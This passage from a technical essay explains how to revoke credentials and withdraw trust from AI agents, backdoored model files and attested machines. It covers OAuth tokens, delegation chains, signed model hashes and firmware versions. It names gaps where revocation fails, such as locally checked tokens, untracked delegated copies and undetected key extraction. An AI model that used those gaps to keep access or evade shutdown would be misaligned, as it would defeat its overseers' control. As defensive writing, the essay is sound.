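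Someone who has the issuer's signing key can make new tokens without asking for a renewal. Hatagale reports in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the intruder at Hugging Face did this. Stopping it requires every relying party to remove the matching public key, and they will then also reject legitimate tokens signed with the old key. In a planned key change, the issuer distributes a new key and lets both work for a while. After a theft, that overlap gives the thief more time, so the company may have to remove the old key at once and accept an interruption in service.

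### Agent tokens and the agents they pass work to

An OAuth authorization server can revoke a token at any time, but a service may keep accepting it. If the payroll service checks each token with the authorization server, it rejects a revoked token on the next request. If it checks the signature and expiry date itself, it accepts the revoked token until that token expires. Local checks are faster and keep working when the authorization server is down, so the choice resembles the one between OCSP and short-lived certificates.

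A third option is the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, in which the issuer sends messages to subscribed services. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages for events such as the end of a session or a change to a credential. South also describes OpenID Provider Commands, which let a login provider instruct a service to end a particular account's session. The payroll service still has to subscribe, match each message to the right agent and act on it. If a message is lost, the service will carry on as before.

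Delegation makes this much harder, and South calls the problem largely unsolved. If Maria's expenses agent gets a narrower token for its translation agent from a central server, the server has a record of that token and can refuse to renew it. With macaroons, the expenses agent can narrow its own token and pass it on without contacting the issuer. The issuer has no record of which agents hold copies, so it can't notify them when Maria withdraws her permission.

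Cutting off every agent further down the chain could also be wrong, because the translation agent may work for the sales team as well. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, VERA, that records delegation as a graph, with a link for each grant of authority. When somebody revokes a link, an agent keeps its access if at least one independent, valid path still leads to it. This is sensible when Maria has finished with the translation agent, but if an outsider has hijacked that agent, the company has to close all the paths.

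Revocation also can't undo what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang point out that it can block future reads but doesn't cancel a request that another service has already accepted or recall information from someone who has received it. Suppose the expenses agent submits a payment, the connection times out and the company then revokes its token. The agent can't try again, but the payment may still go through. The company has to check with the bank and should treat the money as possibly spent until the bank answers.

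Someone who finds a stolen token often can't revoke it, because only the issuer can. That is why OpenAI had to ask Hugging Face to do it.

South distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity. An agent that has lost its token may still be registered, appear on access lists and own files or accounts, so it could regain access later. To remove the identity, the company deletes it from the central login system and has every connected service do the same. For a misaligned agent, removing the identity matters more than replacing the token.

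### Model files that people have already downloaded

Users can verify a model's Sigstore signature long after the signing certificate expires, so the certificate's expiry won't end trust in a bad model.

Suppose the supplier of the expenses agent's model discovers a backdoor in it. The supplier can delete the files from the hub, which stops new downloads from there. Copies on customers' disks will keep working because they don't need to contact the supplier, and their signatures will still match. The supplier can't force anybody to delete them.

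It can publish a signed notice that it no longer vouches for files with those hashes. Software that checks for such notices could then refuse to install the model, or to load it the next time the agent starts. Security teams could search their machines for the same hashes. A machine that never checks for notices would keep running the model, as would one that had loaded it before the notice appeared and hadn't restarted since.

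The notice would also miss quantized or further-trained copies, because their hashes differ from the original's even though they may still contain the backdoor. Conversions are so poorly recorded that it could be impossible to trace every model derived from a withdrawn one. Even OpenAI, which controlled all the copies of its prototype, at first overlooked one related version.

Revoking the supplier's signing certificate would be a mistake in this case, because nobody has stolen the key and software that honoured the revocation might reject every other model the supplier had signed with it. Revocation is the right response when someone has stolen the key. Users can then keep the models signed before the theft, provided that a trusted service recorded the time of each signature and the supplier knows when the theft happened.

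### Attestation keys and firmware versions

Chip makers mostly withdraw trust by firmware version, which attestation reports include. (Firmware is a chip's built-in software.) After fixing a flaw, the maker raises the version it considers up to date, and relying parties can refuse reports from chips running anything older. In Intel's and AMD's designs, the key behind the report depends partly on the firmware version, so a chip with old firmware can't simply report the new version.

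Fixing a flaw can take weeks or months, because the maker has to write and test the fix and cloud operators have to install it, often by restarting machines that customers are using. Until they have, a relying party must either keep accepting servers with a publicly known flaw or raise its minimum version and reject legitimate servers that haven't been updated.

A maker can also revoke the certificate for a single chip if it knows that somebody has extracted that chip's key. Researchers usually report extracting a key, but a thief would not. The maker may then never learn which certificate to revoke, because an attestation forged with that key looks the same as a real one.

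Requiring a newer firmware version would not have stopped TEE.fail, which extracted keys from fully updated machines. New firmware might replace the stolen key, but an attacker who still had the machine could extract the next one. A hardware ledger like Apple's works better because it lets the relying party reject a suspect machine without waiting for the chip maker.

Withdrawing trust from a machine doesn't take back secrets it has already received. If a key server sent the machine the decryption key for a model's weights, refusing its next attestation won't remove that key. The developer can encrypt the weights again with a new key, but this protects only against someone who hasn't yet copied the weights.

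### When revocation causes the outage

When a relying party honors a revocation, it also blocks the credential's legitimate uses. In 2020 Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke more than 3 million certificates because of a bug in its own checks. It revoked only 1.7 million, because revoking the rest would have broken sites that hadn't yet replaced their certificates. An outage led Microsoft to stop replacing old signing keys, including the one that Storm-0558 later used.

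For an agent, the decision can be written as a comparison. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that revocation would prevent, and C the cost of stopping the agent by mistake. Revocation is worthwhile on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

In the earlier example of a single detector, about 1% of alarms were real, so revocation would be worthwhile only if the harm it could prevent were about 100 times the harm caused by an interruption. With two independent detectors, 91% of alarms were real, and revocation would be worthwhile even if the harm it could prevent were only a tenth of that caused by an interruption. A company that automatically revokes credentials on weak evidence will have frequent outages, and anyone who learns how to set off the alarm can cause more.

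Smaller steps do less harm if they turn out to be mistaken. The company could suspend the expenses agent's permission to make payments but still let it read receipts, or decline to renew the agent's token while somebody investigates.

Short token lifetimes create a risk of outages, because agents can't work for long without the identity service that issues the tokens. If agents renew tokens halfway through their lifetime, a company has at least 12 hours to repair a broken identity service with one-day tokens, but as little as 30 minutes with one-hour tokens. A company that shortens token lifetimes to limit the damage from theft therefore needs a more reliable identity service.

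Revoking a shared credential cuts off every agent that uses it, as happened at OpenAI on 5 July. If each agent has its own credential, a false alarm about the expenses agent delays some refunds but leaves the company's other agents working.
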